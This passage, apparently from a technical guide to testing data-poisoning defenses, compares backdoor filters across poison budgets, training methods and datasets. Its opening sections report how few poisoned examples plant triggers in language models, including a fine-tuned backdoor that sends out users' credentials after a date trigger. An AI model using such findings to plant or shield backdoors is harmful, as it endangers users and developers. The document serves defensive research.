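Fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to respond, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. Passing 80% attack success took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered more than the hundredfold change in dataset size. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

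Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did lose nearly all of its backdoor when a long run of clean examples followed the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the full post-training that a commercial model goes through, but attack success dropped sharply in smaller simulations of it. They described the attack a filter has to stop, but they did not test any filters against it.

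### Where counting poisons falls short

The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the behavior the attacker wants. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a model to send out a user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year. Over 161 runs, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data, and no run succeeded with fewer than 750. Near that boundary, four runs with the same data but different random seeds had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

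Later training can also increase the amount of poison an attack needs. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports runs on a model with 4 billion parameters and a corpus of 100 billion tokens. At poison rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after post-training. If those rates count tokens, the lower one is 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Each setting had only one run, but the results suggest that enough poison to plant a backdoor in pretraining may not be enough to keep it through post-training.

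The effect of poisoning doesn't always grow with the number or share of poisoned examples. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the rate of unwanted behavior was 70% after training on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples, but only 26% after training on 150,000 of each. The second mixture had about 30 times as many poisoned examples and ten times the share. With 500 poisoned examples, by contrast, adding clean examples weakened the effect. Experimenters therefore can't assume that the largest amount of poison is the hardest test.

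### What rising poison rates do to filters

Abad and colleagues measured how the poison rate affects 15 defenses. They picked 1% and 5% because these are the most common rates in the literature, then added 0.5% as a subtle attack and 20% as a crude one. The table shows their CIFAR-100 results for three defenses that screen the data, averaged over attacks and networks. Incompatibility clustering cleans the dataset before training. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), then clean accuracy, in percent.

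| Poison rate | Poisons | Spectral signatures | Meta-Sift | Incompatibility clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 250 | 41.4 / 53.6 | 8.3 / 12.6 | 55.9 / 69.2 |
| 1% | 500 | 63.5 / 57.9 | 22.7 / 12.3 | 65.7 / 68.5 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 79.6 / 55.0 | 47.5 / 12.2 | 80.0 / 66.7 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 95.3 / 46.5 | 68.3 / 9.1 | 95.1 / 63.9 |

The table can't establish that spectral signatures handles small attacks but fails on large ones, because Abad and colleagues don't report the undefended ASR at each poisoning rate. They report it only by attack and network, averaged over the rates. The overall average on CIFAR-100 is about 74%. BadNets averaged 98%, so it must have been near full strength at every rate. Two other backdoors, Blended and WaNet, averaged 59% and 43%, so their ASR could have risen steeply between 0.5% and 20% poisoning even without a filter.

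The last column suggests such a climb. At rates of 1% and above, spectral signatures and incompatibility clustering are within about two points of each other, although they work differently. The simplest explanation is that neither did much and both columns roughly follow the undefended attack. Spectral signatures may have helped at 0.5%, where its ASR is 14 points lower, but its accuracy is also 16 points lower.

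Meta-Sift's 8% ASR at the lowest poison rate, the best-looking result in the table, comes from classifiers that labeled only about one in eight ordinary images correctly. On ImageNet, the same method kept accuracy near 71% and ASR at or below 1.4% even at a 20% poison rate. A budget curve from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to results on another.

A fixed removal quota can produce a rising curve by arithmetic alone. Suppose a filter always deletes 1,000 of 50,000 images, as Meta-Sift did in the SAGE comparison. Even if it ranks every poison ahead of every clean image, the results change with the rate:

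| Poisons | Highest possible recall | Poisons left, at best | Clean images deleted, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100% | 0 | 750 |
| 500 | 100% | 0 | 500 |
| 2,500 | 40% | 1,500 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9,000 | 0 |

The quota makes the filter discard clean images when there are fewer than 1,000 poisons and leave some poisons in the data when there are more. An experimenter who tests only at 2% poisoning, where the quota exactly matches the number of poisons, would see neither problem.

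Raising the quota along with the budget shifts the damage to accuracy. De Gaspari and colleagues varied the budget in a transfer-learning test that trained a final layer on 500 images. Their undefended baseline is 100% by construction, so any rise in the curve must come from the filter. Deep k-NN generally worked at low budgets but quickly failed as the number of poisons grew. This fits its design, since enough poisons close together can outvote the clean images around them.

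The ASR curve for spectral signatures is misleading. Against Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, ASR started to fall once the poison budget passed about 8%, but De Gaspari and colleagues explain that the filter was by then discarding more of the dataset, and accuracy fell as well. At a budget of 14%, the classifiers were right on 60% and 64% of test images, compared with 88% for one trained on clean data, and the attacks still succeeded about three times in four.

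The 14% figure also shows why it is safer to report a count than a percentage. Fourteen percent of the 500 images would be 70, but each class had only 50, and the paper describes an attacker who can alter images but not add them. Either the poisons were extra images or the percentage refers to something else. A table giving the number of poisons, and whether they replaced clean images, would have resolved the ambiguity.

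### The poisons a filter leaves behind

Recall is a share, and what reaches the model is a number. If an attacker plants P poisons and a filter has recall r, then

remaining poisons = (1 − r) × P

A filter with high recall can therefore still leave enough poison for the attack to work. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied a classifier of one-second voice commands in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks*. Their attacker laid a quiet clap over 5,407 of the 85,511 training recordings and labeled them all "left". Without a defense, the attack succeeded 99.75% of the time.

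Thebaud and colleagues tested how many poisons the attack needs by keeping only 1, 2, 4, and so on, and retraining each time. A few dozen were enough to sharply increase attack success. Removing 99% of the poisons leaves 54, which is in that range.

Their own filter learns features from the recordings without using the labels, groups similar recordings into 1,000 clusters, and deletes any recording whose label differs from the most common label in its cluster. A second pass repeats the clustering on refined features. The table's counts of remaining poisons were calculated by applying the formula to their removal percentages.

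| Filter | Poisons removed | Poisons left | Clean data removed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5,407 | 0% | 99.75% |
| Random deletion | 29.78% | 3,797 | 30.04% | 99.51% |
| Activation clustering | 4.23% | 5,178 | 24.39% | 99.26% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.27% | 1,608 | 43.29% | 99.51% |
| Label-free clustering, one pass | 99.57% | 23 | 7.42% | 1.72% |
| Label-free clustering, two passes | 99.72% | 15 | 5.50% | 0.25% |
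| Perfect filter | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0.25% |

Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisons but made no difference, because the remaining 1,600 were still many times more than the attack needed. Removing 99.57% instead of 70% changed the result. With a barking dog as the trigger, the two-pass filter removed 97.56% of the poisons, leaving about 130, and the attack succeeded 22% of the time.

The same recall has a different meaning against a small attack. Take 250 poisons, the number of documents that worked for Souly and colleagues.

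| Recall | Left from 250 | Left from 5,407 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 2,163 |
| 90% | 25 | 541 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 54 |
| 99.9% | 0 or 1 | 5 |

Since 100 documents failed in their experiments, a filter with a recall of only 60% might have been enough there. In general, if an attacker plants P poisons and needs more than T of them to get through, the filter needs a recall of at least 1 − T/P. For a T of 100, that is 60% against 250 poisons and 99% against 10,000. An attacker who can easily add poisons can therefore overcome a good filter by planting more, unless the larger group is easier to find.

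The formula treats all poisons as interchangeable, which suits a backdoor whose poisons all carry the same trigger. It suits gradient matching less well, so there P and r should count only the effective poisons. The poisons left after filtering are also the ones that were hardest for the filter to recognize, so they are not a random sample.

### How far each image may change

A larger ε lets the attacker change an image's features more, which strengthens the attack but can also make the poisons easier to detect. In the SAGE comparison, gradient matching succeeded more often at a larger ε, but deep k-NN also caught more of the gradient-matching poisons.

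De Gaspari and colleagues' analysis helps explain the link. They compared their poisons with clean images of ships, using statistics from several layers of the network. The poisons that resembled ordinary ships by this measure failed, while the effective ones were grouped with frogs, the class of the target image. Their filter therefore deletes any image that is closer to the center of another class than to its own. On average, it let through less than 4% of the attacks in their CIFAR-10 tests.

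That average covers bounds from 10 to 30. At 30, an attacker can change each pixel by almost four times what the standard bound of 8 allows, and a person might well notice. Averaging over the bounds hides whether a filter works at the small ones, where its signal should be weakest, so each bound needs its own row.

A stronger alteration can make poison harder to filter out. Thebaud and colleagues varied the volume of the clap, the nearest equivalent to ε in their audio test. Their filter removed 99.8% of the poisons with the clap at 2% volume and 99.7% at 10%. At 50%, it removed only one of 5,407 poisoned recordings (0.02%), and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. They don't explain the drop, but a loud clap probably made the poisoned recordings sound so alike that they formed their own clusters. The filter would then keep them, because "left" would be the most common label in those clusters.

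The limits on number and size also interact. *RPP* (2026) reports that backdoor attacks struggled when both the poison rate and the trigger were small, and argues that no defense is needed once ASR drops below 50%. That threshold is too high for a backdoor, because an attacker who can present the trigger repeatedly will soon succeed even at 40% ASR. *RPP* also found that a poison rate of 0.3% could push ASR above 95% on a dataset with very uneven classes. A few poisons can outweigh the clean examples of a rare class, so a low overall rate does not guarantee a weak attack.

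### Which budgets to run

For CIFAR-10, a reasonable set is 50, 250, 500, 2,500 and 10,000 poisons, or 0.1% to 20% of the training set. A clean-label attack can use at most 5,000, the number of training images in its target class. Each count also needs a run without the filter. At the lowest counts the attack may fail even in that run, and the experimenter should then report that the filter was not tested.

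A comparison should include low poison budgets because some filters depend on having many poisons to find. Thebaud and colleagues also tried deleting suspects only from the class with the most suspects, which spared clean data. Against 5,407 poisons, this version cut ASR to about 5%. They then poisoned only a tenth of the recordings of the word "no", about 313, and without a defense this attack was as strong as the larger one. The filter picked the wrong class and left every poison in place, and ASR was 97.5%.

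Low budgets are also closer to what an outsider could achieve, as Schwarzschild and colleagues' image searches suggested.

High poison budgets are less realistic, but they show where a filter fails. Poisons can exceed the number of images the filter is set to remove, outnumber clean images among the nearest neighbors it checks, or make up most of a class. A filter that fails only at a 20% budget may still be useful to a developer who collects data from thousands of sources, but one that fails at 1% probably isn't.

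Two further runs help separate the effect of the poisons' share of the dataset from the effect of their number. One uses the same 500 poisons with half the clean data, and the other uses twice as many poisons with the same clean data. If the filter's recall changes in the first run, its quota or its clustering depends on the share, and its CIFAR-10 score will not carry over to a larger dataset.

Thebaud and colleagues' deletion experiment is worth repeating for each attack because it gives a curve of ASR against the number of poisons left, which shows the recall a filter needs at any budget. For images, separate curves at ε = 8 and ε = 16 would cover the standard bound and the most common relaxed one. Near the steep part of the curve, each point needs several seeds, since Pallakonda and colleagues got both near-failure and near-certain success from the same dataset.

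## Choosing the training method, model and dataset

A filter's score can change with the training, even when the poisoned images stay the same. Most tests cover a narrow range of training setups. Abad and colleagues found that about 73% of the backdoor defenses they reviewed were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. The usual network was a version of ResNet.

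### Short and long training runs

Yang and colleagues' 2022 comparison of EPIC with other defenses used the same 100 poisoned datasets under two training recipes, a standard one of 200 passes through the data and a short one of 40. Each result below lists ASR and clean accuracy in percent, then the running time on one GPU in hours and minutes. Adversarial poisoning, a defense by Geiping and colleagues, creates new poisons during training and mixes them in so that the network learns to resist them, without deleting any data.

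| Defense | 40 passes | Time | 200 passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 / 92.5 | 0:15 | 45 / 95.0 | 1:18 |
| Deep k-NN | 21 / 91.9 | 2:25 | – | – |
| Spectral signatures | 17 / 90.1 | 0:40 | 10 / 93.0 | 3:22 |
| Activation clustering | 9 / 84.2 | 0:31 | 11 / 90.9 | 2:33 |
| EPIC, strength 0.2 | 1.3 / 89.0 | 0:19 | 1.0 / 89.7 | 1:35 |
| Adversarial poisoning, middle setting | 1 / 90.7 | 2:02 | – | – |

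Spectral signatures cut the number of successful attacks from 25 to 17 in the 40-pass runs and from 45 to 10 in the 200-pass runs. After 40 passes, activation clustering had about half the attack success rate of spectral signatures, though it lost 8 points of accuracy. After 200 passes, its attack success rate was no longer lower. Someone who ran only 40 passes could reasonably have picked the filter that did worse after 200.

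Yang and colleagues don't explain why spectral signatures improved. Both filters inspect the features of a network trained on the poisoned data, so a longer run that lets the attack succeed may also make the poisons easier to distinguish. EPIC's ASR hardly changed between the two recipes.

The table has gaps because some defenses are slow to run. An undefended run takes about five times as long with 200 passes as with 40. At that ratio, adversarial poisoning with 200 passes would need about ten and a half hours for each dataset, or 44 days of GPU time for all 100. Yang and colleagues therefore tested it and deep k-NN only with the 40-pass recipe, which Geiping and colleagues had used earlier.

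That choice left adversarial poisoning, EPIC's closest rival, out of the harder test. In the short runs it matched EPIC's ASR with slightly better accuracy, but its ASR might rise against an attack that succeeds nearly twice as often. Deep k-NN was also left out. It lowered ASR by only four points in the short runs, but the attack there was so weak that there was little to stop, and longer training might have helped deep k-NN as it helped spectral signatures.

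Raising the perturbation bound ε from 8 to 16 makes the short training recipe more informative while keeping each run at 15 minutes. At the larger bound, gradient matching succeeded on 90% of 20 datasets after 40 passes. EPIC at its weakest setting and adversarial poisoning at its middle setting each cut the success rate to 10%.

### Training that starts from an existing network

Many developers never train a network from scratch. Besides transfer learning, they can use fine-tuning, which also starts from a trained network but updates all of its layers.

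EPIC reduces accuracy much less in these settings than in from-scratch training, where it also lowered accuracy by about 6 points against the backdoor attack Sleeper Agent. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a network on data poisoned by Bullseye Polytope, EPIC cut ASR from 80% to zero without reducing accuracy.

Backdoor filters tend to get worse. Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, compared seven existing detection methods with their own across 56 attack settings and several ways of training. Their filter, ASSET, uses 1,000 trusted clean images, which don't need labels. It trains a detector network in alternating steps:

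1. Adjust the detector to lower a loss on the trusted images.
2. Adjust it to raise a loss on images from the untrusted dataset.

Clean images in the untrusted dataset resemble the trusted ones, so the two steps roughly cancel out for them, while the second step leaves the poisons with a high loss. If poisons are rare, the second step acts mostly on clean images, and the gap in loss between the two groups shrinks. ASSET therefore uses a small extra network to pick the most suspicious images in each batch, and raises the loss only on those. Finally, it fits a bell curve to the lower half of the losses and deletes the images that fall far outside it, so it needs no removal quota.

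The table shows recall in percent. In the first four columns, the attacker poisoned 20% of the training data with either BadNets or Blended. The from-scratch figures come from Pan and colleagues' counts of the poisons each filter missed. The last column shows results for CTRL, an attack that hides its trigger in an image's color frequencies, with 1% of the data poisoned. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between features, and STRIP checks whether a network's prediction stays the same when another image is laid over the suspect image.

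| Filter | BadNets, from scratch | BadNets, fine-tuning | Blended, from scratch | Blended, final layer only | CTRL, self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 92 | 82 | 98 | 12 | 1 |
| SPECTRE | 98 | 85 | 99.7 | 69 | 0.4 |
| Beatrix | 99 | 64 | 99.7 | 13 | 73 |
| Activation clustering | 89 | 22 | 97 | 1 | 37 |
| ABL | 54 | 60 | 50 | 49 | 20 |
| STRIP | 97 | 92 | 83 | 67 | – |
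| Confusion Training | 99.8 | 95 | 63 | 0 | – |
| ASSET | 99.9 | 99 | 99.9 | 99 | 97 |

Spectral signatures and activation clustering found nearly all the Blended poisons when the network was trained from scratch, but few when only the final layer was trained. A likely reason, given by Pan and colleagues, is that a pretrained network already has useful features, and training on the poisoned data changes them too little to separate the poisons from clean images. The attack also used fewer poisons, about 1,000 instead of 10,000, because the fine-tuning set had only about 5,000 images and 20% of them were poisoned.

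High recall didn't always stop the attack. Confusion Training found 95% of the BadNets poisons in the fine-tuning test, but about 50 remained and ASR was still 93%, compared with 97.5% with no filter. Only ASSET stopped this attack, with an ASR of 10%.

### Training without labels

In self-supervised training, a network learns from unlabeled pictures, for example by producing similar features for two altered copies of the same photo. A developer then trains a final layer on a small labeled set. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the attacker poisons only the unlabeled pictures.

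Most filters weren't designed for training without labels. Confusion Training and STRIP need labels, so Pan and colleagues left them out. Activation clustering and Beatrix normally work class by class, but without labels they had to handle all the images together, which partly explains their low recall.

How well an attack works also depends on the self-supervised method. CTRL's undefended ASR was 61% with SimCLR, 56% with MoCo v3, 40% with BYOL and 16% with a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Another table in the same paper gives 81% for SimCLR. Two older attacks succeeded on less than 10% of triggered images even without a filter, and the older filters found at most a tenth of those attacks' poisons.

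Some later defenses for self-supervised networks don't filter training data. *DEFUSE* (2026) describes one that takes a suspicious network and checks each input for a trigger. This defense also applies when an attacker controlled the training and handed over a finished network, leaving no dataset to filter.

### A retest of the final-layer results

ASSET's strong results came from its designers' own tests. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) retested it alongside five other filters for developers who have the resources to train only the last few layers. They froze a network pretrained on another dataset and trained a three-layer classifier on top of it using CIFAR-10 images, with 20% of the images in the target class poisoned.

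None of the filters stopped either attack. ASSET found 32% of the BadNets poisons and 23% of the Blended ones, which left ASRs of 65% and 87%. Confusion Training found none. Spectral signatures did best against Blended, lowering ASR from 89% to 39%, but deleted 37% of the clean images and lowered accuracy by 6 points.

The result contradicts Pan and colleagues less directly than it appears to. Zhang and colleagues note that ASSET normally trains a full extra network, which the developer in their setting lacks the computing power to do, and they attribute its failure to the limited training. They were also proposing a rival defense. A developer with enough computing power to train the full network may still get results closer to Pan and colleagues' figures.

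Zhang and colleagues also showed that transfer learning can reverse the assumption behind ABL that networks learn poisoned images faster than clean ones. With a frozen network, their classifier learned both at a similar pace for the BadNets attack and learned clean images faster for Blended. When ABL picked out the 392 easiest images in a poisoned set of traffic signs, none was poisoned, and unlearning them cut accuracy from 78% to 47%.

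### From MNIST to ImageNet

In their main experiments, Abad and colleagues varied the dataset and network together. They ran 15 defenses against five attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. Only three of the defenses clean the training data the way a filter does: spectral signatures, incompatibility clustering and Meta-Sift.

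To show which attacks worked, the table gives the range of ASR without a defense across the four networks, in percent. WaNet slightly warps the image, and AdvDoor uses a pattern optimized to fool networks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 97–99 | 80–83 |
| Blended | 100 | 37–99 | 85–91 |
| WaNet | 54–100 | 34–48 | 48–68 |
| AdvDoor | 3–6 | 96–100 | 0 |
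| Narcissus | 0.1–0.2 | 47–84 | 0.2–2 |

Only the CIFAR-100 results cover all five attacks. On the other two datasets, AdvDoor and Narcissus failed even without a filter, so the results there cover only dirty-label attacks.

On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues conclude that outlier filters such as spectral signatures often preserved accuracy but left the backdoor active. However, the average accuracy of spectral signatures under attack was about 20 points below that of the undefended networks. Incompatibility clustering reduced the ASR of BadNets, the simplest of the attacks, from about 98% to 94%. Narcissus was especially hard to stop, and the methods with the lowest ASR against it, including Meta-Sift, had accuracies below 10%.

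Meta-Sift was the only method that worked on ImageNet, with an attack success rate of at most 1% and accuracy between about 66% and 80%, depending on the network. The other methods left the backdoor in place, ruined the classifier or didn't finish. NAD, a repair method, collapsed even on clean ImageNet data, though it had been among the best on CIFAR-100. PDB, which plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's, had been the best on MNIST but didn't finish on ImageNet.

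PDB, incompatibility clustering and AIBD all ran past the 10-hour limit. Some ImageNet runs timed out after 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 GB of memory.

Meta-Sift's ImageNet result may depend on whether the networks were pretrained. The successful runs averaged about an hour and a half each, far too little time to train ViT-B/16 from scratch on more than a million images, so the networks almost certainly started from pretrained weights. A network that already recognizes the classes can stay accurate after training on a small, clean subset, but one that starts from random weights can't. This would also explain Meta-Sift's collapse on CIFAR-100, if most of the networks there were trained from scratch. Abad and colleagues don't test this explanation, so a developer who plans to train from scratch on a large dataset shouldn't rely on the ImageNet result.

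### Why filters fail on larger datasets

The number of classes is part of the problem, because a dirty-label backdoor usually gives all its poisons the same label, which puts them in one class. If an attacker adds P relabeled images to a class with n clean ones, the poisoned share of the class is P / (P + n). The table shows this share at a poison rate of 0.5%, the lowest that Abad and colleagues tested.

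| Dataset | Classes | Clean images per class | Poisons | Poisoned share of target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 250 | 33% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 1,280 | about 6,400 | 83% |

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both treat poisons as a minority within their class. On ImageNet, even the smallest attack left clean images in the minority, so a filter that deletes unusual images would tend to delete clean ones. Holding the number of poisons fixed instead of the poisoning rate avoids much of this problem.

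A filter also has less data to work with when classes are small. Spectral signatures estimates a direction in each class's features, and ResNet-18 produces 512 features per image. A CIFAR-100 class has only 500 images, fewer than its features, so the estimate is noisy. Mistakes also do more harm, since wrongly deleting 250 clean images removes 5% of a CIFAR-10 class but half of a CIFAR-100 class.

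Abad and colleagues attribute many of the timeouts to clustering in feature space and repeated optimization, both of which require a lot of computation and scale badly. Comparing every pair of images takes about 1.25 billion comparisons on CIFAR-10 and about 820 billion on ImageNet, roughly 650 times as many. Comparing images only within each class reduces the increase to about sevenfold, because ImageNet's classes are small.

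### Changing the network

The choice of network affects how well an attack works even without a filter. Wu and colleagues found that BadNets was especially strong on VGG-19, but that attacks whose trigger varies from image to image were generally weaker there than on networks with residual connections, which let signals skip layers. They suggest that these connections may amplify the backdoor. A filter could therefore seem to do better against these weaker attacks on VGG-19 even if it found no more poisoned images.

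Vision transformers differ more from the networks on which researchers developed most filters. They cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, while convolutional networks scan it with small local detectors. In Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, the Blended attack succeeded 99% of the time on ViT-B/16 and between 37% and 51% on the three convolutional networks. The Narcissus attack succeeded less often on the transformer, at 47% compared with 61% to 84% on the convolutional networks.

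Many defenses did worst on the transformer. Trap and Replace, which confines the backdoor to part of the network and then replaces that part, left an attack success rate of about 7% on DenseNet-121 and 51% on ViT-B/16. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) also reports that defenses that work well on convolutional networks perform significantly worse on vision transformers, citing BackdoorBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard. Both comparisons include many defenses that aren't filters.

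Pan and colleagues' results for filters were more mixed on ViT-Tiny, a small transformer. They fine-tuned it on STL-10, a ten-class dataset, using the same four attacks as in their CIFAR-10 tests with ResNet-18. Compared with those tests, the average recall of spectral signatures fell from 47% to 27%, but Beatrix's rose from 59% to 77% and Confusion Training's from 64% to 94%. The transformer may not have caused these changes, because the dataset also changed.

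Transformers also usually start from pretrained weights, which makes it hard to separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Pretraining can also weaken the attack. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), fine-tuning on data with 1% poison did not plant a BadNets backdoor in the two smaller of three vision transformers, so the experimenters had to raise the rate to 10%. A filter tested on those two networks at the usual 1% would have had no working attack to stop.

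### A minimum grid for a small budget

Abad and colleagues recommend covering different kinds of network, dataset and attack instead of adding more of the same kind. An experimenter with one GPU can do this by starting from the usual setup and changing one part at a time:

| Data | Network | Training | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | From scratch, 200 passes | Agreement with published results |
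| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | From scratch | Many small classes |
| CIFAR-10 | Pretrained ResNet-18 | Final layer only | Features the poison can't change |
| CIFAR-10 | Pretrained ResNet-18 | Fine-tuning | Features the poison can change slightly |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pretrained vision transformer | Fine-tuning | A different architecture |

The last two rows differ only in the network, so any gap between them measures the effect of architecture more fairly than most published comparisons do.

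BadNets is a practical attack for every row because it worked on every dataset and network that Abad and colleagues tested. Blended is a useful second attack, since Wu and colleagues found that most defenses struggled with it. The experimenter can start with 250 poisoned examples in each row. If the attack fails without a filter, as it may on the transformer, they should add more until it works and report the results at both 250 and the final number.

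To compare four filters against one backdoor, each row needs ten training runs: five on poisoned data, including one with no filter, and five on clean data. At Yang and colleagues' 78 minutes per run, the first row takes 13 hours. The Tiny ImageNet row should take about ten hours, since their undefended run on it took an hour. The other rows should take less time because they use pretrained networks, which need fewer passes over the data. Running the whole grid with one seed would then take about two days.

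Reusing one trained network across filters saves more time. Pan and colleagues needed 1,800 seconds to train the poisoned network that most filters inspect, but only 63 more seconds to run spectral signatures and 123 to run activation clustering. The undefended run already produces that network, so every filter can use it.

Targeted attacks take far more compute because each trial requires training a network. Training on twenty poisoned datasets, each with four filters and once undefended, would take 130 hours with the full recipe, so it makes sense to test targeted attacks only in the first row. The short recipe with an ε of 16 cuts this to about 25 hours, plus the time the filters themselves take.

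The grid leaves out full ImageNet, but an experimenter can still check whether a filter would run at that size. A pretrained network can extract features from a million images in one pass, and the filter can then run on those features with no further training. This test measures only time and memory, but it can reveal a clustering step that would take more than ten hours.

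## Configuring each filter, and why papers disagree about the same one

Researchers have to choose a filter's settings before running it, so two papers that report results for "Deep k-NN" or "Meta-Sift" may cover quite different procedures. The table lists the main settings of four filters and the values researchers have used.

| Filter | Setting | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | Number of neighbors that vote, k | Number of images in a class (50 or 5,000) |
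| EPIC | Strength, the share of images chosen as centers | 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 |
| EPIC | Passes through the data before the first deletion | 10, 20 or 30 in from-scratch training |
| EPIC | Passes between deletions | 1 in transfer learning, 2 or 10 from scratch |
| Meta-Sift | Number of images to select as clean | 1,000 by default |
| SAGE | Verified images | Two clean ones per class and two poisons |

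### Quotas that match the number of poisons

A real defender has to guess the right removal quota for a filter, but an experimenter knows how many poisons there are and can set the quota to match. Geiping and colleagues did so openly in their 2021 comparison. The 2019 paper on Deep k-NN also used a matched quota, but didn't mention the match.

Peri and colleagues compared Deep k-NN with a simpler filter that deletes the images farthest from their class average in feature space. Against feature collision, the simpler filter was set to delete 1% of each class, or 50 images, and the attacker had planted 50 poisons in one class. The filter removed about half of the poisons.

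In each convex polytope attack, the attacker planted five poisons in a class of 50 images. The simpler filter found 509 of 510 poisons over 102 attacks and deleted 9.1% of the clean images. That percentage matches a quota of five deletions from each of the ten classes, which would remove five poisons and 45 of the 495 clean images. If the attacker had planted ten poisons, the same quota would have left at least five in place in each attack.

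An evaluator can check for this by dividing the quota by the true number of poisons in the attacked class. If the ratio is close to one, the filter needs another run with the same quota and two or three times as many poisons.

Deep k-NN has no quota, but k also limits how many poisons it can handle. If n poisons sit together inside the target's class and k is more than 2n, the poisons can't make up half of any neighborhood, and clean images from the target's class will normally outvote them.

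Peri and colleagues tested this on the convex polytope attack with eight networks. The defense reached nearly full strength at a k of 10, twice the number of poisons, but accuracy fell sharply once k passed four times the class size. They recommend a k of one to two times the class size, which a defender can set without knowing the number of poisons. This advice assumes classes of similar size. The defense got worse when the target's class had less than 70% as many images as the others, but copying images in the small class until the sizes matched restored it.

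### Default settings or tuned ones

Abad and colleagues ran all 15 defenses with the default settings from each defense's official code. They had found that researchers usually picked these settings by experiment and gave no clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar situation.

To measure how well one configuration carries over to new data, they introduced the mean absolute difference score, or MADS. For one experiment e, it takes the defense's ASR on each dataset i and computes the average, μₑ. It then measures how far each dataset's ASR lies from that average, and averages these distances over all datasets and experiments:

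MADS = (1 / (E · D)) Σₑ Σᵢ |ASRₑ,ᵢ − μₑ|

E is the number of experiments and D is the number of datasets. Suppose a filter leaves an ASR of 0% on MNIST, 45% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on ImageNet in one experiment. The average is 45%, and the distances from it are 45, 0 and 45 points, with a mean of 30. In a second experiment, the ASRs are 20%, 35% and 50%, which gives a mean distance of 10. The filter's MADS is the average of the two, 20 points. With three datasets, the highest possible score is about 44 points.

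Most of the defenses varied a lot between datasets. Only three scored near zero: Trap and Replace, PDB, and I-BAU, a method that repairs a trained network. Abad and colleagues point out that none of the three is a good defense on ImageNet. Trap and Replace and I-BAU ruined the classifier's accuracy there, and PDB didn't finish.

A filter that does nothing can also have a low MADS. With no defense, BadNets had an ASR of 99.9% on MNIST, 97.4% on CIFAR-100 and 79.7% on ImageNet with a ResNet-18. These figures give a MADS of 8.4, much better than that of the filter in the example. The score also reflects differences in the attack's own strength between datasets. It is informative only alongside the average drop in ASR and the clean accuracy.

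Default settings can understate how well a filter works. A setting chosen for CIFAR-10's ten classes may work badly on ImageNet's thousand, and a short search might find a better one. Abad and colleagues accept that using defaults "may (and probably did)" make several defenses look worse than they could be, but argue that defaults are the only fair and realistic option. They recommend that anyone who does tune put the same effort into every defense in the comparison.

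The reply is stronger for ASR than for accuracy. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR, so they can't tune a filter to lower it. They can measure accuracy, though, and would change the settings or drop the filter if their classifier got 0.1% of its answers right, as happened with spectral signatures on clean ImageNet data. The accuracy collapses in that study are therefore better evidence about the default settings than about what the method can do.

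Saving computing time is another reason to use defaults. Abad and colleagues' experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, and trying three configurations per defense instead of one would have raised that to over 500.

A fair compromise is to tune every filter in ways open to a real defender. Han and colleagues chose two design settings for SAGE by its accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images, without any poisoned data. An experimenter could also tune on one kind of planted poison and test on other attacks. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead varied their method's thresholds and plotted the average ASR over the same 11 attacks that they used in their main comparison. Their method seems to tolerate poor choices, since the average ASR stayed below 30% even at the worst thresholds.

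### How large and how clean a trusted set must be

Defenses that need a trusted set differ greatly in how many verified images they assume. Han and colleagues list sizes from 100 images to 10,000, which is 20% of CIFAR-10. The detection accuracy of De-Pois, the defense that assumes 10,000, falls from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 when the verified share drops toward 0.5%, or 250 images.

The trusted images also have to be clean. Zeng and colleagues tested five defenses that rely on trusted sets, and their performance collapsed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. One of the five detects triggers by their frequency patterns and uses 100 trusted images. A single poisoned image among them made it perform worse than random guessing.

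That much contamination can easily happen by accident. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned and a defender picks 100 images at random, the chance of including at least one poison is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Inspecting the images by eye helps little against clean-label attacks. Zeng and colleagues' annotators missed such poisons so often that, at their miss rate, the chance would still be about 58%.

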